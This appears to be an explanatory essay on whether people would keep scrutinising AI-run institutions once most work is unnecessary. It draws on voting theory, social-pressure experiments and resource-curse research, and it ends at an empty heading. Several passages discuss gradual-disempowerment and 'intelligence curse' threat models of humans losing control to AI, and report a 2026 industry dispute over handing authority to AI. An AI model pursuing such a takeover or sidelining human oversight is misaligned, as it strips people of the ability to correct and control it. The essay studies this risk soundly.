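# Human incentives to keep overseeing AI-run institutions when most work is unnecessary

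## What would people have to oversee, and why might they stop?

Human oversight of AI-run institutions is the work people do to check, judge and correct organisations in which AI systems make most of the decisions. These organisations may be public, such as tax offices and benefits agencies, or private, such as banks and insurers. People already oversee human-run institutions because they pay taxes and want something for the money, earn a living as auditors or reporters, or want to know why an office turned them down. Several of these reasons could weaken if AI systems came to produce most wealth. Nobody has lived in such an economy, so researchers have to study partly similar cases, such as states that depend on oil revenue, people without jobs, and staff who supervise automated systems.

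### Watching, judging and sanctioning

Oversight consists of watching what a system or institution does, judging it, and being able to correct or punish it. Watching and judging together make up scrutiny. Accountability exists where those who decide must answer for their decisions and others can sanction or replace them.

Suppose a national benefits agency runs almost entirely on AI. The system decides a million claims a year, writes to claimants and handles first appeals. A few dozen human staff remain, under a director and a minister. Then the system starts misreading handwritten doctors' letters, and over a year it wrongly refuses 2,000 disability claims.

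Citizens hold the first evidence, because each of those claimants has a refusal letter that looks wrong. To recognize it as more than bad luck, a claimant has to compare the letter with the rules and mention it to somebody else. Officials are further from individual cases. With 2,000 bad refusals in a million claims, an auditor's random sample of 500 files contains one on average, and more than a third of the time it contains none. The auditor needs complaints to know where to look. Experts, here statisticians, doctors and engineers who test AI systems, can submit pairs of invented claims that differ only in whether the doctor's letter is typed or handwritten, and compare the results. That test is cheap and decisive, but somebody first has to suspect that handwriting affects the decision.

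People need some knowledge to judge an institution's work. The claimant needs a rough idea of what they are entitled to by law. Legislators have to decide whether 2,000 wrong refusals are acceptable in exchange for a fast service, given that the clerks who used to do the job may have made more mistakes. Experts have to identify what causes the fault and whether fixing it would create new ones.

Some groups have more power to impose sanctions than others. Claimants can appeal, sue, protest and vote. Legislators can hold hearings, change the law or withhold money, and a regulator can fine the supplier or order the agency to switch the system off. Experts can do little of this themselves, so their findings matter only when someone with authority acts on them. The AI system has no salary or post to lose, so any penalty has to fall on a person or a company. Accountability in an automated agency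 therefore depends on there being a director, minister or supplier whom others can penalize.

### How far AI has displaced work

AI abundance means an economy in which AI produces most goods and services and most people do not need to work for a living. Both parts of this definition matter, because if machines did all the work but people had no income, the result would be poverty.

The United States in late 2026 is far from a world where most work is unnecessary. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). That rate makes the labour market look somewhat stronger than it is. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) points out that the rate fell that month because people left the workforce, which shrank by a million over the year.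 Economists quoted in the press attributed much of that decline to ageing and lower immigration. Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November and blamed AI for 28 percent of them, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026). Those AI-attributed cuts amount to about 21,000 jobs in a labour force of some 170 million. Employers' stated reasons are also weak evidence of their real ones, because blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to poor sales.

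The ties between work and public life are still mostly in place, and AI abundance remains a forecast. Many people in the industry take that forecast seriously, more because of what AI systems can do than because of the jobs figures.

### What work does for oversight

Workers who see income tax taken out of every payslip have a reason to ask how the government spends it, and a government that needs their money has an incentive to respond. The idea that people demand a say and good services in return for their taxes is called the fiscal contract. Under AI abundance, the state might collect most of its money from AI companies, and citizens without wages would no longer have this reason to ask how it is spent.

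Jobs also teach skills that are useful outside work, such as running a meeting or writing a complaint that gets a reply, and they introduce people to others who know how an office works. People may well gain both elsewhere if they have the time.

Expert careers also support oversight, in a narrower but important way. A welfare lawyer or medical statistician spends years learning the trade, partly out of love for it and partly for the pay and status. If AI does the paid work, junior jobs will disappear first, and people will lose the usual way of learning to recognize, for example, that a benefits system has misread a doctor's letter.

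The state also depends on workers such as clerks, nurses and soldiers, who can strike, resign, refuse an order or talk to reporters. A benefits agency with 10,000 employees has far more possible witnesses to its mistakes than the automated agency, which has a few dozen, most of whom see only summaries.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

In the essay series The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) argue that if AI replaces human work, those who command AI will lose their incentive to invest in people. They call this the intelligence curse. They give two reasons why "powerful actors", meaning states, corporations and bureaucracies with large resources, look after ordinary people. People bring in money through taxes or profits, and they can threaten an actor's hold on power through votes or revolt. A state that lives on taxing work gains from schools, roads and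 fair courts because these make its workers more productive. If AI does the same work more cheaply, the state no longer earns back the money it spends on schools.

Their model is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its people's work. In the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022. By their figures, oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and they propose that the curse has taken hold when other countries' budgets come to look like these. This is an unreliable warning sign because it would include Norway, which they describe as the great success among oil states. Still, they have reasons to think AI could be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to build up other industries, and an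 oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army.

The Intelligence Curse grants that wealth would reduce the harm, since a very rich society can afford to be generous, but it doesn't treat abundance as a sufficient safeguard. Drago and Laine write that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point, and that people should worry about "the long-run stability of any arrangement where you have no power". They borrow a historical case from MacInnes and colleagues (2024). Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could carry bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and power spread out. On this view, rulers share power with the people they need, and AI could reduce the number they need to very few. Drago and Laine don't think this is inevitable. They accept that culture and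 institutions are slow to change, and claim only that incentives prevail in the long run.

Jan Kulveit and co-authors (2025) argue more broadly that small, steady gains in AI capability could be enough for people to lose control. They call this gradual disempowerment, in contrast to the more common stories in which machines suddenly outwit or betray the people in charge. Economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they could not run without human workers, audiences and officials. As AI fills these roles, people lose influence over all three, and a loss in one causes losses in the others. Economic power shapes politics and culture, and changes in culture alter what people buy and vote for. Kulveit and co-authors believe the loss of influence could become impossible to reverse.

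Drago and Laine expect human elites to keep the gains, at least for a while. Kulveit and co-authors describe a version that nobody needs to want or even profit from, which makes it harder to find someone to hold responsible.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, after a dispute that had been building for some weeks, the heads of the largest AI companies disagreed publicly about how much people should leave to AI. In October Dean Ball, who leads work on long-term futures at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that AI will take over running governments and companies. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," Ball said, adding, "I despise the silent consensus." He also said that believers in this consensus would have predicted far more joblessness than there is if they had known five or ten years ago what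 AI can do today (Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). On November 11 the writer Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, described an employee of a large AI lab who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule over people. "It's not my preferred outcome," the employee said, but it was better than everyone dying.

Two weeks later, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. As Mills describes it, the argument for handing over authority starts with self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the machine is safer, insisting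 on a human driver leads to more deaths, and the same would hold for medicine or disaster prevention. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told an interviewer in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to machines. He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even where people make worse decisions.

Rivals disagreed. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

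Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to attribute to him the view that people should surrender their free will. In a post quoted at length in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that the reporting had confused letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task, such as designing a cancer drug, from beginning to end. He also said that the rivals "repeat slogans" about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its original story.

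The two camps' stated positions are close, since both say people must stay in charge. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is useful, but the benefits agency shows how it can become unclear. Deciding one disability claim is a task, while deciding a million a year under rules that no human has reread since the system went live is close to governing. The agency remains acceptable because people look at what it does and can change it. In these exchanges, neither camp explained why people would make the effort to do so.

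### Would people keep watching?

Drago and Laine, like Kulveit and co-authors, mainly ask whether institutions would still have reasons to serve people. Whether people would still have reasons to watch institutions is a separate question. A government might badly want votes even though hardly anyone looks at its benefits agency, or it might need nothing from its citizens even though they check every decision.

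Whether people keep overseeing institutions strongly affects whether the powerful keep caring about people. Drago and Laine give two reasons why the powerful care, money and votes, and AI directly removes only the money. An unemployed voter's ballot still counts as much as an engineer's. But voters can punish a minister for 2,000 wrong refusals only if they hear about the refusals and connect them with the minister. Norway, which avoided the resource curse, also suggests that oversight matters. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, credits the country's success with oil to institutions that it had before the oil came, including media that were "actively evaluating and commenting upon the workings of the system".

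AI abundance could give people new reasons to keep overseeing institutions. Someone whose whole income is a public payment has more at stake in the benefits agency than a taxpayer does, and more free time to read its reports. These are serious reasons to doubt that people would stop. But people don't always watch the institutions they depend on, and they may spend their free time on other things, so the question needs evidence.

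If people did stop overseeing an institution, it could become less responsive, which would lead more people to stop. Suppose complaints to the benefits agency fall by half because fewer claimants think complaining is worth the trouble. The director, looking for savings, sees that the complaints office has little to do and closes part of it. Replies now take months instead of weeks, so more claimants decide that complaining is useless, and the number of complaints falls again. Human checking looks slow and expensive next to a system that decides in seconds, and each cut leaves fewer people who know how to do it. The government no longer needs these claimants as workers or taxpayers, so it suffers no obvious harm. Everyone in the example still has the right to complain and to vote, even as human oversight shrinks. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If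 AI Takes Over?* (2026), worries that no clear event would mark a loss of this sort.

The same loop can also strengthen oversight. An auditor can use a few hundred complaints about handwritten letters to decide which files to pull, a legislator can question the minister about the audit, and the next claimant can see from a public correction that writing in was worth an afternoon. But the loop starts only if the first few hundred people believe complaining is worth their time before they have seen any result.

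## Why does anyone watch a government when one person changes so little?

A claimant who loses a disability benefit because of a misread letter has good reason to complain. If the benefit is worth $12,000 a year and one appeal in four succeeds, an appeal has an expected value of $3,000, well worth an afternoon of filling in forms. Finding out whether the same error has affected 2,000 other people takes much longer and brings the claimant little or nothing. A voter who finds out can almost never change who runs the agency. Economists have argued since the 1950s that sensible people don't do this sort of work.

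### Rational ignorance

In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, the economist Anthony Downs (1957) assumed that people gather information only while the next piece is worth more than what they give up to get it, which is mostly time. Information can help a voter choose the better party, but that choice changes the voter's life only if their one vote decides the election, which almost never happens in a large electorate. Even a little effort to become informed therefore outweighs the expected benefit, however much damage the wrong party would do. Staying uninformed for this reason is called rational ignorance. In a book of the same year, which OpenStax's *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections* quotes, Downs thought it probable that for a great many citizens rational behaviour "excludes any investment whatever in political information per se."

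Downs accepted that most people would gain if voters in general were well informed, because governments would have to follow policies that served the majority. But each person gets those gains whether or not they inform themselves, so each leaves it to others. Governments solve the same problem in national defence by making everyone pay taxes. They can't make everyone well informed, because people disagree about what a citizen should know, knowledge is hard to measure, and checking it would be intrusive. Downs thought no democracy had gone further than compulsory school lessons in civics and history.

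He acknowledged that some people stay informed anyway, because they enjoy politics, expect a very close election, or want to sway other voters or lobby the government. Of these reasons, lobbying matters most for the automated benefits agency. The company that supplies its AI system will learn the rules in detail because it could win or lose a large contract, while the average voter has no comparable reason to learn them.

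### What a vote is worth

Two political scientists, William Riker and Peter Ordeshook, put this kind of reasoning into a formula in 1968. A person votes if

pB + D > C

Here p is the probability that the vote decides the election, and B is how much better off the voter would be if the preferred candidate won. D is whatever the voter gets from voting itself, such as the satisfaction of doing a duty. C is the time and effort that voting takes.

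If a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result, and a win for the better party is worth $50,000 to the voter, pB is half a cent. If voting takes half an hour that the voter values at $10, D has to supply almost all of the $10. For pB alone to cover the cost, the voter's personal stake would have to exceed $100 million.

The calculation changes if voters care about other people. Suppose the better party would leave each of 100 million people $50 better off, a total of $5 billion. A 1 in 10 million chance of causing this is worth $500. Someone who values a stranger's dollar at two cents of their own would count that as $10, which matches the cost of the trip. A mildly generous person can therefore have good reason to vote, even in a very large country, where the chance is smaller but more people stand to gain. But they still have to find out which party is better, which takes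 more than half an hour.

Adding D also makes the formula fit whatever people do. If somebody votes, D must have been large enough, and if they stay at home, it must have been too small. According to a short retrospective on the paper, *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (2006), the original aim was to show that people respond to how close an election is, but adding D raised the question of whether the two men had made voting rational only by "rendering the concept of rationality a tautology." Researchers can get around this problem by deliberately changing D and seeing whether more people vote.

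### Duty and social pressure

Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, did this with letters. They split D into the private satisfaction of doing one's duty and the pride or shame of others knowing whether one did it. The second part should grow with the chance that others find out. Before Michigan's August 2006 primary, they took 180,002 households, left 99,999 alone, and sent each of the others one of four letters. All four urged people to do their civic duty and vote.

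| What the household received | Turnout |
|---|---|
| No letter | 29.7% |
| A reminder of civic duty | 31.5% |
| The reminder, plus notice that researchers would check who voted | 32.2% |
| The reminder, plus the household's own voting record | 34.5% |
| The reminder, plus the household's and the neighbours' records | 37.8% |

The letters that listed voting records promised an updated chart after the election, so people whose letter included their neighbours' records could expect those neighbours to learn whether they had voted. That letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points, more than four times the effect of the plain reminder. Each extra vote cost $1.93, compared with roughly $20 for door-to-door canvassing. The pressure worked about equally well on people who voted often and people who seldom did.

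It also annoyed people, and many who received the neighbours' records phoned the researchers to demand to be taken off the list. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes field experiments, adds that the effect later weakened, perhaps with time and perhaps because a presidential contest overwhelmed it.

The experiment is good evidence that social pressure gets people to vote, at least among registered voters in a quiet primary. The result applies poorly to scrutinising a government, because voting leaves a public record, while neighbours can't tell whether someone has read an auditor's report or compared refusal letters. Social pressure could support that kind of work mainly where people do it together, as in a claimants' group that expects its members to turn up.

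D also covers other motives. Some people vote out of loyalty to a party, a union or an ethnic group. Others want to express a view, as a football crowd cheers without expecting to change the score, and some follow politics because they enjoy it. None of these motives depends on changing the outcome, but they don't necessarily lead people to watch what matters. A loyal partisan may watch the other side's ministers closely and forgive their own. People who follow politics for fun may pick up trivia rather than policy. In surveys during the 1992 American presidential campaign, 85 percent of respondents knew that President Bush had a dog named Millie, while 15 percent knew that both he and Bill Clinton supported the death penalty.

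### Which issues get attention

The figures about Millie come from *Electoral Competition with Rationally Inattentive Voters* (Matějka and Tabellini, 2021), which is mainly about what voters choose to learn. It assumes rational inattention, meaning that absorbing information takes effort even when it is free to read, so people stop taking in more once the effort outweighs the benefit. In the model, two candidates set policies, and voters have only an imprecise idea of each candidate's policies, which they can improve with effort. The candidates know who is likely to pay attention to what, and choose their policies accordingly.

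Attention to a policy runs from 0, where the voter learns nothing, to 1, where the voter sees it perfectly. When uncertainty is small, the best level for a voter is approximately

attention = 1 − cost / (stake² × uncertainty)

Attention can't fall below a small minimum, which stands for what people pick up by accident. "Stake" here means how much a small departure from the expected policy would matter to the voter, and "uncertainty" means how far the policy might depart from what the voter expects. With cost and uncertainty both set at 1, a stake of 4 gives attention of 0.94, a stake of 2 gives 0.75, and a stake of 1 gives only the minimum. Because the stake is squared, the cost of information has to fall to a quarter to offset a halving of the stake.

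Candidates gain little from pleasing people who won't notice, so they cater to those who pay attention. Attentive voters tend to be small groups and people with extreme views, since policy usually ends up far from what they want and they have more to gain from any shift. Matějka and Tabellini tested part of this with American election surveys from 2012 and 2016. People with extreme views on all three of government spending, globalization and civil rights scored about 20 percent above average on attention to politics, after allowing for age, income, education and other traits. This is only a correlation, and following politics closely might also make people more extreme.

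In the model, voters pay the least attention to policies that affect everyone alike. They expect any candidate to handle these roughly as they would wish, so they see little point in checking. As a result, governments spend too little on things that benefit everybody and too much on favours to particular groups. In the benefits agency, disabled claimants would notice a cut to their own payments, so a minister would hesitate to make one. But hardly anyone checks whether the system reads evidence correctly in general, even though everyone wants it to.

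The model explains what people pay attention to once they already care about voting well, but it doesn't solve Downs's puzzle. Matějka and Tabellini assume that voters want to cast a "meaningful vote" and so gather information as if their own vote would decide the election. They point out that giving voters a fixed small chance of being decisive would have the same effect as raising the cost of information in proportion. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, the cost would be ten million times higher, and almost everyone would learn only what they picked up by accident.

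### People who would rather not be involved

Many people may not want to take part at all. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse concluded from focus groups and a 1998 national survey of Americans that most people want democratic procedures to exist but seldom be visible. People want to be able to hold the government to account on the rare occasions when something moves them to. The rest of the time, they want to be sure that officials aren't using their positions to enrich themselves. Ideally, Hibbing and Theiss-Morse write, people want "responsiveness and accountability to be unnecessary."

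*The Perils of Voice and the Desire for Stealth Democracy*, a talk by Theiss-Morse (2002), reports that 86 percent of the survey's respondents thought politicians would do more good if they would "stop talking and just take action." Eighty percent believed that Americans broadly agreed on the country's most important problem, yet only 6.5 percent named crime, the most common answer. People who think everyone agrees have little patience with debate and tend to suspect that special interests are behind it.

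The focus groups also discussed time. Gary said that people let things across town go, even things that irritate them, because they have to work their eight hours to pay the bills. If he were typical, an end to work would bring people into politics. But Carol had gone to a city council meeting only because a class required it, and afterwards stayed at home, where it was warm and *Wheel of Fortune* was on. John asked how many people with no time for politics still make time to watch the hospital drama *ER*. Theiss-Morse takes such remarks to mean that people lack the motivation to make time for politics.

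Hibbing and Theiss-Morse found that people most resent self-dealing in government. An AI system draws no salary and has no relatives to hire, so it seems free of self-dealing. People might therefore like an AI-run agency and scrutinize it less than a human office that made as many mistakes, even though the system's supplier has interests of its own.

Michael Neblo and colleagues disputed the idea that people just want to be left alone. When they put their own statements to the public, 92 percent agreed that officials should discuss and debate things thoroughly before making major changes. Levine's *who wants to deliberate?* lists their statements beside the older ones. Large majorities agree with conflicting statements, which suggests that many people are ambivalent or will agree with anything that sounds sensible.

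Anand Sokhey, one of the researchers, said the team also found that people would be more willing to take part if politicians seemed more responsive and less corrupt (University of Colorado Boulder, 2011). Younger people and people who weren't white were willing to join political discussions too, contrary to the usual view that participation appeals mainly to older, richer white people.

Under AI abundance, it matters a lot whether people dislike politics itself or only the politics they see. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse hold that people dislike politics even at its best. If so, free time alone won't get them to take part. On Neblo's account, more people would be willing to complain to a benefits agency if it answered complaints. Both could be partly right, because agreeing to join a discussion is a much smaller commitment than following an agency for years. When the task is routine checking,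 people are probably more like Carol, who spends her evening in front of the television.

### How abundance would change the calculation

The chance of casting the deciding vote would hardly change, since the electorate would stay about the same size. Even if a voter's personal stake rose tenfold, the expected benefit of voting (pB) would rise only from half a cent to five cents. Higher stakes could still matter a good deal to people who want to vote well when they choose what to read.

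Those stakes could rise or fall. An extra $1,000 means less to someone who already has plenty, so comfortable people would have less reason to follow small changes in policy. But someone who lives on a single public payment could lose their whole income through one decision, with no wage to fall back on. The same person might ignore the agency that pays them while the payment seemed safe and watch it closely once a cut looked likely. We can't tell from theory which effect would be larger overall, because that depends on how safe people believe their income is.

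People might watch a universal income that pays everyone equally less closely than a benefit that the agency grants to some and refuses to others, because voters in Matějka and Tabellini's model pay least attention to policies on which they all agree. This would change if AI companies campaigned to cut the payment, because it would then be in dispute.

Under the model, people look less at an AI-run agency that behaves as expected year after year, because they have less to learn by looking. That is sensible as long as the agency is reliable, but 2,000 wrong refusals among a million decisions would be too few to change what most people expect of it.

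People with more free time give up less to watch a government, other things being equal. A worker who could earn $20 in an hour gives up $20 to spend it on an audit report, while a person without a job gives up only an hour of leisure. Matějka and Tabellini mention an earlier version of their model in which relief from poverty frees poor people to follow politics, which makes politicians more likely to help them. Better entertainment has the opposite effect because it makes an hour of leisure worth more. If AI systems made films and games to fit each person's taste, spending an evening on the audit report would mean giving up much better entertainment than people have now. Theory is enough to work out the direction of each effect, but not which would be larger.

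The spread of digital media offers a partial test. When a few television networks and newspapers supplied most news, people looking for entertainment couldn't avoid some politics. The political scientist Markus Prior argued in 2007, in work that Matějka and Tabellini draw on, that greater choice left some people much better informed and others less so. Americans on average knew no more about public affairs in 2007 than in the late 1980s, even though information had become almost free. AI could make information even easier to get, but easier access evidently doesn't make people want it. If more abundant information widened the gap, people who enjoy politics would watch the government more and many others would watch it less, and accountability would depend on whether a few keen watchers are enough.

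People without jobs would also miss some of the news that reaches them without effort, unless they found other company in which politics comes up. Downs's four examples of such "free" information were conversation with business associates, small talk with friends, the newspaper in a barber shop, and the radio on the drive to work. Two of the four depend on having a job.

Duty is the hardest term to predict because the formula leaves out where it comes from. Gerber and colleagues suggest that a norm of voting could collapse quickly once fewer people follow it, because those who still do would find it harder to shame the rest, but their experiment didn't test this. Some people may feel they have a duty to watch the government because they pay for it, and that feeling could fade if their work were no longer taxed. Others may feel it simply because they are citizens, and they would have no reason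 to stop. The formula counts both feelings as D, which has to supply nearly all of the $10 for any voter who thinks only of their own gain.

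## Do governments that live on resource money escape scrutiny?

Some governments, most of them oil exporters, already fund most of their spending without taxing their people's work. Political scientists have argued for half a century over whether people in these countries demand less of their rulers. If they do, and the lack of such taxes is the reason, a state funded by AI profits might also face less scrutiny.

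### The theory of the rentier state

Economists use the word rent for income that comes from owning something scarce, such as an oil field, rather than from work. In 1970 Hossein Mahdavy, writing mainly about Iran, defined a rentier state as one that receives large rents from foreign people, companies or governments. In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, the Egyptian economist Beblawi (1987) narrowed the definition to states where only a few people produce the wealth, the rest share it out or spend it, and the government receives most of the rent. The Arab oil states of the time fitted this definition closely, since oil supplied more than 90 percent of their budget revenue and no more than 3 percent of their workers produced or distributed it.

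Beblawi thought that an economy living on resource money breaks the link between work and reward, because income depends on a person's situation, above all on citizenship. During Kuwait's stock market boom, the government allotted every citizen some shares in new companies. People who didn't want theirs sold the right to buy them, using their citizenship certificates as proof. Beblawi wrote that budgets in oil states were spending plans, with almost nothing to collect, and that citizens who paid virtually no taxes were "far less demanding in terms of political participation." He treated this last point as common knowledge and offered no measure of what citizens demanded.

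### Citizens' motives and rulers' means

Ross (2001) tested the theory in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and examined whether oil exports predicted the score five years later, controlling for the country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it was a Western-style industrial economy. Oil alone lowered the score by about 1.5 points in a country as dependent on it as Kuwait or Nigeria. The effect was largest in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new field that exported $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

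Oil could have this effect in several ways, not all of which involve citizens losing interest. Ross added a measure of each to the model to see whether oil's own effect shrank.

| What oil money does | What it changes | Result of the 2001 test |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the government tax lightly | Citizens' motive to demand a say | Countries that relied more on taxes were more democratic; oil's effect shrank by 17% |
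| Pays for jobs, subsidies and favours | Rulers' means of buying consent | Higher government spending went with less democracy; oil's effect shrank by 7% |
| Pays for soldiers and police | Rulers' means of repression | Higher military spending went weakly with less democracy; oil's effect shrank by 6% |
| Makes a country rich without creating skilled jobs | Citizens' ability to organize and bargain | Industrial jobs went with more democracy, but the link from oil to fewer such jobs was weak |

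Only light taxation bears directly on citizens' reasons to watch the government. Repression works even on people who want a say as much as anyone else. Favours require the ruler to have money, but they also reduce people's motivation by leaving them with less to complain about. Some scholars add that oil-rich governments stop independent groups from forming, which again depends on the government's resources rather than on a change in what people want.

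Taxation had the largest measured effect in the table, but it left most of oil's effect unexplained. The link between taxes and the democracy score disappeared when Ross measured them two or three years apart, and he concluded that people respond to a tax rise immediately or not at all. That fits poorly with the idea that a deduction from every payslip keeps workers alert for decades. John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist whom Ross quotes, accepted that harsh taxes in the region had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but he saw no sign that they had led to demands for democracy.

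The 2001 data offer little support for the idea that education can replace work. Three of the four measures of employment in industry and services were associated with more democracy, while school and college enrolment made no detectable difference. One explanation is that skilled workers can bargain with a government that needs them, while educated people without jobs can't. However, the tests covered at most 76 countries for jobs and 96 for education, and oil itself no longer had a clear effect in the countries with data on jobs.

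In a footnote to the same article, Ross reported that the effect of oil disappeared when he compared countries only with their own past instead of with one another. Researchers debated this discrepancy over the next decade.

### Two centuries of data or thirty years

Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in much more than oil, so comparing the two reveals little about oil's effects. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to solve this problem by comparing each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no general tendency for resource income to weaken democracy. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, resource income and democracy rose and fell together in 19, moved in opposite directions in eight, and showed no clear pattern in the other 26.

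Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with the same data. They objected that comparing a country with its own past is misleading when most of the world is becoming more democratic. Suppose an oil state gains 10 points on a 100-point democracy scale while similar states without oil gain 30. It is more democratic than before, but oil may have reduced its gain by 20 points. Oil also mattered little for most of the two centuries studied. No country produced any before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four produced much of it. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments seized control of their oil industries in the 1970s. By one estimate they cite, governments received half of all oil profits in the early 1960s, and such seizures had raised their share to 98 percent by 1974.

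Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate, but after 1980 those without it did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. When Andersen and Ross let oil's effect change around 1980 in Haber and Menaldo's model, they found that oil income reduced democracy after the change, though the size of the effect depended heavily on the year they chose. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered democracy by 1 point on a 100-point scale over five years if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Andersen and Ross believe that government control of the money explains the change, but they say they can't prove it because they lacked reliable data on when each country took over its oil.

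Researchers disagree partly because they study different questions. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) reports that large oil income sustained over years helps authoritarian governments survive, while a short-term rise has no consistent effect. An analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil harms democracy. But research on whether oil weakens existing democracies gives mixed results, and some of it suggests that oil makes them more stable. The evidence is therefore stronger that oil helps dictators stay in power than that it makes voters lose interest in a government they can remove.

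Some researchers doubt even the wider claim. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three standard measures of democracy and freedom. *New evidence on the oil democracy nexus*, which covers 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014, reports a curse that depends on which other influences the analysis accounts for. Schmoll and Swenson see substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilizes authoritarian rule, but they write in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that scholars still disagree about whether a political resource curse exists.

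### When the oil runs down

If oil money shields governments from public pressure, they should become more accountable as that money declines. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tracks 36 countries from ten years before their oil output peaked to twenty years after. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved in line with those of other oil producers. Fifteen years after the peak, their scores were about 9 points higher on a 100-point scale than that comparison would predict. The gain was about 13 points in countries whose output peaked after 1980, roughly the gap between Denmark's and Chile's scores in 2019. It reached 20 points in the largest producers, but that group contained only six countries.

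In the 27 countries with data, government revenue fell by about 10 percent of national income within ten years of the peak. Pro-democracy protests became more common and elections more competitive. Repression didn't change for the first decade and then fell.

These results fit either account of what oil money does. A government short of money may raise taxes and give people a reason to ask questions, or it may run out of favours to hand out. People may also protest because they are getting poorer. Andersen and colleagues didn't measure which of these happened. The countries that peaked after 1980 had been falling behind countries without oil, and after the peak they stopped falling behind but didn't catch up. Wars, coups or other political events happened close to the peak in 13 of the 36 countries, but the result held when the researchers left out all 13.

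AI income might never run down the way oil income does. An oil-funded ruler has to expect that the government will someday need its people's money again, but a ruler funded by AI might not have to.

### Windfalls inside democracies

Towns with elections are a closer match than Saudi Arabia for AI abundance in a rich democracy, where voters can remove their government. Towns in one country also share its laws and much of its history, so comparisons between them are fairer.

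Brazil's federal government gives municipalities money in steps based on population, so a town just above a threshold receives noticeably more than an otherwise similar town just below it. In 2013, Fernanda Brollo and co-authors used these steps to study the effects of the extra money. According to Ross's 2015 review, a 10 percent rise in transfers was associated with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that federal auditors found in random inspections. Sitting mayors also won re-election more often, and the candidates for mayor had less education.

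*The Political Resource Curse Redux* (Jiang, 2024) revisits the theory behind this result, in which extra money makes it harder for voters to control politicians. Suppose a mayor with a budget of 100 steals 5 and spends 95 on services. If transfers then raise the budget to 120, the mayor can steal 15 and spend 105, and voters who judge by the clinics and roads will still see an improvement. They would notice the theft only if they knew how much money had come in. Worse candidates also enter the race, because the spoils of office are worth more to people with less ability.

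This mechanism could easily operate under AI abundance. If public services improved every year, most people would have no obvious reason to ask whether those services should have improved twice as fast. A benefits agency could waste a growing share of its budget while its users grew more satisfied.

Other local studies in Ross's review found similar effects. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels found that oil revenue raised Brazilian municipalities' spending on public services, but that much of the money went missing, most likely through patronage and embezzlement. In mineral-rich parts of India, candidates with criminal records won more elections when world mineral prices rose. Joana Monteiro and Claudio Ferraz found that oil windfalls helped Brazilian incumbents stay in office, but for only one election, possibly because voters eventually worked out what was happening.

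Much may depend on the institutions that receive the money. In *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026) studied Brazil's offshore oil royalties, which are shared out in a way that is close to random from a town's point of view. They expected the money to help mayors win re-election where institutions were weak, because mayors could spend it on favours for supporters, but not where institutions were strong. Oil money did raise re-election rates where institutions were weak.

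None of this shows that people watched less, because a larger budget offers more to steal even if voters watch as closely as before. *Commodity Booms, Local State Capacity, and Development* (2024), a study of mining money in Peru, proposes another explanation, that local offices may be unable to handle sudden sums far above their usual budgets. It uses a local government's tax revenue as a measure of its competence. If tax revenue reflects competence, it is harder to use as evidence for the fiscal contract. Towns that tax well may also govern well because they have capable staff, whether or not taxpayers demand it.

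Two other lines of work come closer to citizens' motives. In Colombia, the economist Luis Martínez found that local services improved more with money from property taxes than with money from oil royalties. In surveys from 15 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, which Ross also reviews, people saw less tax enforcement and wanted democratic government less as resource income rose. These are correlations, and experiments on individual taxpayers can test the link more directly.

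### Kuwait and Norway

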